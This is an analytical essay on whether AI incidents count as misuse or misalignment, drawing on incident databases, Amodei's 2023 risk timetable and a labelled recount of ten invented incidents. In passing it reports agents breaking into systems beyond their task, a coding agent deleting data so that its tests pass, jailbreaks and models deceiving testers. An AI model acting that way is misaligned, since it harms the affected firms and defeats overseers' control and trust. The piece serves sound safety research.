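Atherton classes some incidents as "misuse rather than malfunction". In one, an autonomous agent from CodeWall, built to attack computer systems, reportedly gained unauthorised access to the database of Lilli, an AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. In another, someone reportedly jailbroke Claude to help steal Mexican government data. Atherton puts agents that fail at ordinary work in a separate group. One of these, a Cursor agent, was working on a task in PocketOS's test environment when it reportedly deleted the company's live database.

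The two groups separate hostile or unauthorised use from delegated work that goes wrong, but an attack can be both. If CodeWall's staff told their agent to break into McKinsey's system, they were responsible for the choice of victim. If they told it only to find an interesting target, they had delegated that choice, and the limits they set matter.

Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a test server, and the agent breaks into another company's network to find information that would help. Calling this misuse would be wrong, because the staff wanted the agent to hack only the test server and nobody meant to harm the second company. If the instructions clearly ruled out other networks, the agent's behaviour was misaligned in the broad sense. It might also have been misaligned in the narrow sense if the agent had learned to pursue success in the test as a goal of its own.

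The answer would be less clear if the staff had only said "find a way in". Ezell and colleagues would treat the vague instruction as a contextual factor, along with the decision to give an agent more access than its task required. They concede that the agent and its context can be hard to separate. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. They advise using whichever category best helps to identify a remedy. This is sensible for engineers, who can both tighten the instructions and retrain the agent, but less useful for the second company's lawyers, who have to decide whom to sue.

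### Who takes the blame

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, suggests that identifying a responsible company doesn't make it more likely to respond. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of the incidents, but in only 33% of those with a recorded response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of incidents, but in 29% of those with a response.

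Most of the unknown cases involved deepfakes. Those who responded, such as parents, police and legislators, had no company to hold to account. After someone circulated fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, state lawmakers committed to making such images a crime. Richards and colleagues point out that lawmakers focused on the perpetrators of deepfake abuse, while public debate overlooked how social media companies help hide those perpetrators. The Grok case differs because the company that made the tool was known from the start.

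Companies seldom volunteered an explanation. Of the 163 reports that the database's editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had offered unprompted. When journalists or regulators asked for comment, companies often blamed the user or a third party. For instance, after a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers had been able to tailor it.

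OpenAI's misuse defence resembles these replies, although that doesn't make it false. Any defendant has a reason to argue that someone else caused the harm. Anthropic's disclosure of GTG-1002 was unusual because it was voluntary and included a good deal of technical detail. But the company could blame state-sponsored attackers, and an embarrassing incident is easier to publish when someone else is clearly at fault.

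Blame can also move from the user to the company as similar incidents accumulate. When a partly automated car crashes, people tend to blame the driver. But after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles, Richards and colleagues found that journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to provide the system at all. Similarly, people may focus on the user's history after one death involving a chatbot, but on the product after two dozen lawsuits with similar allegations.

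These patterns are suggestive at best. Almost all of the database's news reports are in English, and only 48 incidents had any tagged response. Richards and colleagues warn that the figures don't represent AI harms in general.

### The facts that decide each case

In each incident, one fact would do most to settle the classification. It isn't the same fact each time.

| Incident | Deciding fact | If yes | If no |
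|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Knowledge: did any copy of Claude have enough information to recognise the lie? | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse |
| Raine | Instructions: did OpenAI intend ChatGPT to respond as the family alleges? | A harmful design | Misalignment, if the allegations about the chats are true |
| Grok | Safeguards: had xAI trained Grok to refuse such requests? | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse if xAI otherwise forbade them, and neither if it allowed them |
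| CodeWall | Intent: did CodeWall's staff choose McKinsey as the target? | Unauthorised use by the staff | Depends on the limits they had set |

Companies hold most of this evidence. Anthropic has Claude's logs, xAI knows how it trained Grok, and CodeWall knows what it told its agent. Of these four incidents, the Raine case is the most likely to get an answer without the company's voluntary cooperation, because the plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its records.

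## Whether misuse really comes first

People who set priorities for AI safety have to do so without waiting for companies to release their logs. Many work from the rough assumption that serious misuse will come soon and misalignment later. This seems plausible because criminals already exist, while an AI system that could cause a disaster for its own reasons may not.

"Misalignment" has the broad sense here unless qualified.

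### Amodei's timetable

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, presented an early version to a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted risks by when he expected them:

- **Short-term risks** already existed or soon would. He listed privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors and propaganda.
- **Medium-term risks** were two to three years away. People might misuse AI to cause destruction on a large scale, especially with biological weapons.
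- **Long-term risks** had no date. As AI systems became more autonomous, people might struggle to control them, and a sufficiently powerful system might threaten humanity.

Amodei expected misuse first because it requires less of the AI. A person who wants to make a weapon may only need advice, while loss of control requires a system that acts, and most systems in 2023 only talked to people. Anthropic had spent six months testing with biosecurity experts whether models could give such advice, and found that the models of 2023 could supply some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected fast improvement because developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speeds were doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year.

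Amodei reasonably argued that large-scale misuse would come before loss of control, but that isn't quite the same as misuse coming before misalignment. His short-term list includes biased and inaccurate models, which can do harm without anyone misusing them, and his long-term list includes misuse of highly autonomous systems.

His two-to-three-year period ended in July 2026. The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude for espionage during that period, in September 2025, although they did not cause the mass destruction he feared. By July 2026, only about ten months later, the AI Incident Database also had entries for problems with autonomy, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reportedly broke into real companies' systems during security tests. These break-ins were far less serious than the most extreme items on his long-term list.

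More recent statements don't all follow his order. In January 2026, Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker's classifier, said he expected many more costly cyberattacks "in the very near future" (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). That supports the first half of the timetable but leaves the second half open. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, uses the categories of misuse and misalignment to help explain risks, but treats most risks as combinations. For example, a malicious person can cause misalignment by corrupting a model's training.

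Misalignment might even come before misuse in the most capable future systems, if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that catastrophic misuse of these systems depends on their being fairly well aligned.

### A growing share of deliberate harm

The incident record appears to support the first half of the timetable. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans rather than AI, while the share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voice or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022.

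Three sources have more exact figures. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. An earlier summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* gives the shares for malicious actors. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026.

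| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents, 2024 and 2025 | 233 and 362, a rise of 55% | Stanford HAI |
| Reports of malicious actors, since 2022 | Eightfold rise | Booth |
| Malicious actors' share, all years | 35% | MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Malicious actors' share, 2025 only | 57% | MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Malicious actors, June 2026 copy | 567 of 1,498 (38%) | Giudici and colleagues |
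| System safety and failures, June 2026 copy | 314 of 1,498 (21%) | Giudici and colleagues |

These figures don't compare misuse with misalignment. The falling category is lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that perform badly, such as a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist. Many of those cases are mistakes. MIT's separate category for AI that pursues its own goals contains very few incidents. On the AI Incident Database's own page, 253 of the 261 labelled system failures are cases of lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most eight of the 988 labelled incidents for all other kinds of system failure.

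The trend therefore mainly shows that harmful uses of AI, especially for deepfakes, have grown faster than reports of unreliable systems. It provides very little evidence about when to expect misalignment.

### A recount of ten invented incidents

Recounting the ten invented incidents below under different labels shows how much the ranking of misuse and misalignment can depend on those labels. An incident counts as "serious" if someone was badly injured or losses reached $1 million. This threshold is crude and excludes the harm to the woman in the fake nude images.

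The recount uses three rules:

1. **Human intent:** an incident is misuse if a person intended the harm. If nobody did, the model's behaviour decides the label.
2. **Failed refusal:** an incident is misalignment if the developer had trained the model to refuse and the model had enough information to know that it should. Otherwise, the human-intent rule applies.
3. **Both causes:** an incident gets every label that fits.

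| Date | Invented incident | Serious? | Human intent | Failed refusal | Both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A scammer clones a boy's voice with a tool that has no refusals, and the boy's grandmother sends $9,000 | No | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| August 2023 | A man makes fake nude images of a colleague with a tool that has no refusals | No | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| February 2024 | A man openly asks a chatbot for malware, gets it despite the chatbot's training, and costs a hospital $3 million | Yes | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse and misalignment |
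| June 2024 | Fraudsters imitate a finance director with a video tool that has no refusals, and steal $20 million | Yes | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| November 2024 | A chatbot flatters a user into giving up his medicine, and he later recovers | No | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| March 2025 | A false security tester tells a flawless story and steals $2 million | Yes | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
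| July 2025 | A false security tester tells a lie that the model recognises, and steals $5 million | Yes | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse and misalignment |
| October 2025 | An agent overloads a power line without having any information about its poor condition, and causes $4 million of damage | Yes | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| February 2026 | A coding agent ignores its instructions and deletes a firm's accounts so that its tests pass, which costs the firm $6 million | Yes | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
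| May 2026 | A stalker tells a chatbot why he wants a woman's address, gets it despite the chatbot's training, and badly injures her | Yes | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse and misalignment |

The totals and dates come out as follows.

| Rule | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake | First serious misuse | First serious misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intent | 7 | 2 | 1 | February 2024 | February 2026 |
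| Failed refusal | 4 | 5 | 1 | June 2024 | February 2024 |
| Both causes | 7 | 5 | 1 | February 2024 | February 2024 |

Whether serious misuse comes before serious misalignment depends on how incidents are classified. Serious misuse comes two years earlier if they are classified by human intent, but four months later if they are classified by the model's failure to refuse. If both causes count, the same incident is the first serious case of each.

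The order depends mostly on the malware incident. Without it, serious misuse would come first under all three rules, because the next serious failure to refuse wasn't until July 2025. Claims about which danger came first are more fragile than claims about which is more common, because reclassifying one incident can move the date of the first case by years but changes a total by only one.

The same could happen with real records. In August 2025 the AI Incident Database recorded that criminals had used Claude Code to extort money from at least 17 organisations. This was misuse if classified by human intent, but misalignment if classified by failed refusal, provided Claude had enough information to recognise the extortion. The second classification would put a misalignment case with real victims about eleven months before the break-ins of July 2026.

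### How many real incidents could move

In the invented list, three of the seven misuse cases move out of the misuse category under the rule of failed refusal. The real share is probably much lower, because only cases in which a model should have refused can move. A deepfake made with a tool that has no refusals remains misuse, and an incident without a malicious person was never misuse.

The best available data come from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers read reports of 499 incidents from two databases and recorded every kind of failure that contributed to each one. They found malicious use in 198 incidents, a failure of safety guardrails in 13, and a lack of robustness to adversarial prompts in 19.

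If every guardrail or robustness failure also involved a malicious user, and no incident had both kinds of failure, 32 of the 198 malicious incidents (16%) could be reclassified. The number is probably lower under these codes, because some guardrail failures cause harm without a malicious user, and an incident can have both kinds of failure.

Moving 16% of the 567 malicious incidents in the June 2026 copy of the tracker, or about 92, would leave 475 under malicious actors and raise system failures from 314 to 406. For the two categories to be about equal, 127 incidents, or 22%, would have to move. This is only a rough comparison, since Li and colleagues studied generative AI and the tracker covers all kinds of AI.

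The 16% could also be too low. If a scammer wrote his e-mails with an ordinary chatbot, a coder working from news reports might see only the malicious use. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told him that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate the owner, Meta, but don't identify the tools the scammers used.

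There is better evidence that many malicious incidents can't be relabelled as misalignment. In the earlier version of the tracker, 329 of the 426 malicious incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Li and colleagues found that deepfakes accounted for most malicious use in the main categories of harm. Every tool they could identify behind fake nude images was built on an open-source model, such as Stable Diffusion, whose safeguards users can usually remove. On this evidence, relabelling would affect at most about a sixth of malicious incidents, unless the unidentified tools include many chatbots that should have refused.

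Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour during the episode that began in late December 2025. At that rate, it produced more images in fifteen minutes than the tracker had incidents in June 2026. If xAI had trained Grok to refuse such requests, counting images instead of incidents would put far more harms under misalignment.

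### The broad and narrow senses

The rule of failed refusal changes nothing if "misalignment" has the narrow sense, because a chatbot can help a thief without having a goal of its own. Of the ten invented incidents, only the coding agent's deletion of the accounts could then be misalignment, provided that the agent had learned to pursue passing tests as a goal.

In the broad sense, the order in the real record may even be the reverse. If the intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021, unintended harms made up more of the total in earlier years. Before 2023, reports often concerned self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than those three together. Some of the older harms were mistakes, but others came from biased systems, which Shah and colleagues count as misaligned if the cause of the bias is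 inside the model. Under their definition, one could fairly say that misalignment came first and misuse later overtook it.

A few versions of the claim that misuse comes first hold under all three rules. The share of recorded harm that people cause deliberately is growing under every rule, because no rule changes what the person wanted. Serious misuse also appeared in the record before clear cases of serious misalignment in the narrow sense. Most recorded misuse would probably still count as misuse after a recount. But the claim that misuse came before misalignment in the *broad* sense doesn't hold.

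### Reporting, exposure and harm

The labels aren't the only influence on the apparent order. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents combines three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

An increase in any of them raises the count. Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much the measures can differ. The figures below compare two years of conversations in which people in the US sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A "harmful reply" is one that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

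| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | About half |

Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that total harm from chatbots rose by less than the number of records in the database, while harm per conversation fell. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimates are uncertain because they use OpenAI's figures to represent every company's chatbots. In the model, the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen was only 59%.

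Nobody has managed a similar calculation for most misuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried it for cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't reach a classification, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. The eightfold rise in reports of malicious actors might therefore mean that AI has become more useful to criminals, that more criminals use it, or that journalists have become more interested in the subject.

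Other researchers disagree about the direction of the reporting bias. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes because they are sensational and easy to understand. But according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), victims of voice-clone fraud often don't report it to the authorities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI inflates the count of incidents, while familiarity with AI reduces coverage of each one, and that the second effect is probably much larger.

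The number of reported AI incidents can rise while their share of AI news falls. The OECD's monitor of news reports recorded 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, but the OECD notes that incidents have declined as a proportion of all AI news.

Researchers can try to adjust for the amount of use, but good data are scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Because no authority counts deepfakes, the paper estimated exposure from the popularity of software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The trend describes how reporting changed as tools became available, but doesn't measure the risk to any one person.

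The bias that matters most for the timetable comes from who can report each kind of harm. A deepfake often has a victim who can go to the police or a journalist. If a model deceives its testers, perhaps only the developer's staff will know. Li and colleagues make a similar point about guardrails, noting that companies have little incentive to publish the problems they find during development. Misuse would therefore seem to come first even if both problems had appeared at the same time.

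### Forecasts of catastrophe

A count of ordinary harms is weak evidence about catastrophes. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, most malicious incidents of recent years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks on people, and very few were cyberattacks. We can infer little from a rise in voice-clone scams about whether someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. Amodei based his forecast on tests of what models could do, so the right way to challenge it would be with better tests.

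The small number of recorded cases of narrow misalignment is just as inconclusive. Most systems of the early 2020s only answered questions, so they had little chance to pursue a goal of their own.

Some of the data are closer to what the forecasts cover. The number of malicious incidents that harmed more than 1,000 people has risen significantly in two years, according to another page of the MIT tracker. Giudici and colleagues argue for measuring severity as well as frequency. Using ratings of ten types of harm, they found that severity was most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. A plain total doesn't show this because it counts a disaster and a minor nuisance equally.

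"Misuse comes first" can also mean two different things in a forecast. It may mean that the *risk* of a misuse catastrophe begins earlier, or that the first *catastrophe* will be one of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 1% a year from now on, and that the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is zero for three years and 3% a year after that. Misuse then has about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe before the other risk begins. After that, misalignment is three times as likely to be first. If those rates continued until one of the two happened, the chance that misuse came first would be

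0.03 + (0.97 × 0.25) = about 27%.

So a person could accept that misuse is the earlier risk and still expect the first catastrophe to come from misalignment.

The labels may matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. Most deepfakes don't require a model with strong safeguards, but a biological weapon might require help from one of the most capable models, which leading developers train to refuse such requests. If a terrorist got that help by jailbreaking a model, the first major misuse catastrophe could count as misalignment under the rule of failed refusal. The figure of one sixth for today's incidents would then be a poor guide to catastrophes. It would be a better guide if the terrorist used a stolen or open-source model, both of which Amodei warned about in 2023.

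### What would change for funders and governments

Relabelling a harm should change few priorities by itself. Amodei wanted safety tests to put national security risks first, including misuse of biology and cyber systems, because they were severe and near-term. Those reasons still apply if someone calls a jailbroken model misaligned. He expected the risk of autonomous systems escaping control to come later, but he also wanted tests for it before it arrived.

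Labels matter more when an organisation uses them to divide its budget. If a funder counted failed refusals as misalignment, it might pay for more refusal training out of its alignment budget. But that training would do little about deepfakes made with tools that don't refuse requests. For today's harms, Li and colleagues recommend non-technical measures such as public education, disclosure and careful regulation.

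People may also need to start work first on a danger that arrives later. Suppose that defences against misuse take one year to build and the world needs them in three, while research on misalignment takes ten years and the world needs it in eight. The misalignment research should then have started two years ago, even though that danger is further away.

As a partial answer, Amodei suggested working on nearer risks as practice for long-term ones. Practice in testing models and protecting their weights should help against both. Practice in training refusals may help less, since OpenAI's experiments with helpful-only models suggest that a lack of refusals and a broadly harmful character are separate faults.

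Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see promise in AI control, which includes methods for limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. They want more research that lowers the risk of an AI takeover without giving people finer control over a model's behaviour. A funder who can't tell which danger will come first has a good reason to support that work, because it is less likely to make a model more useful to a malicious owner.
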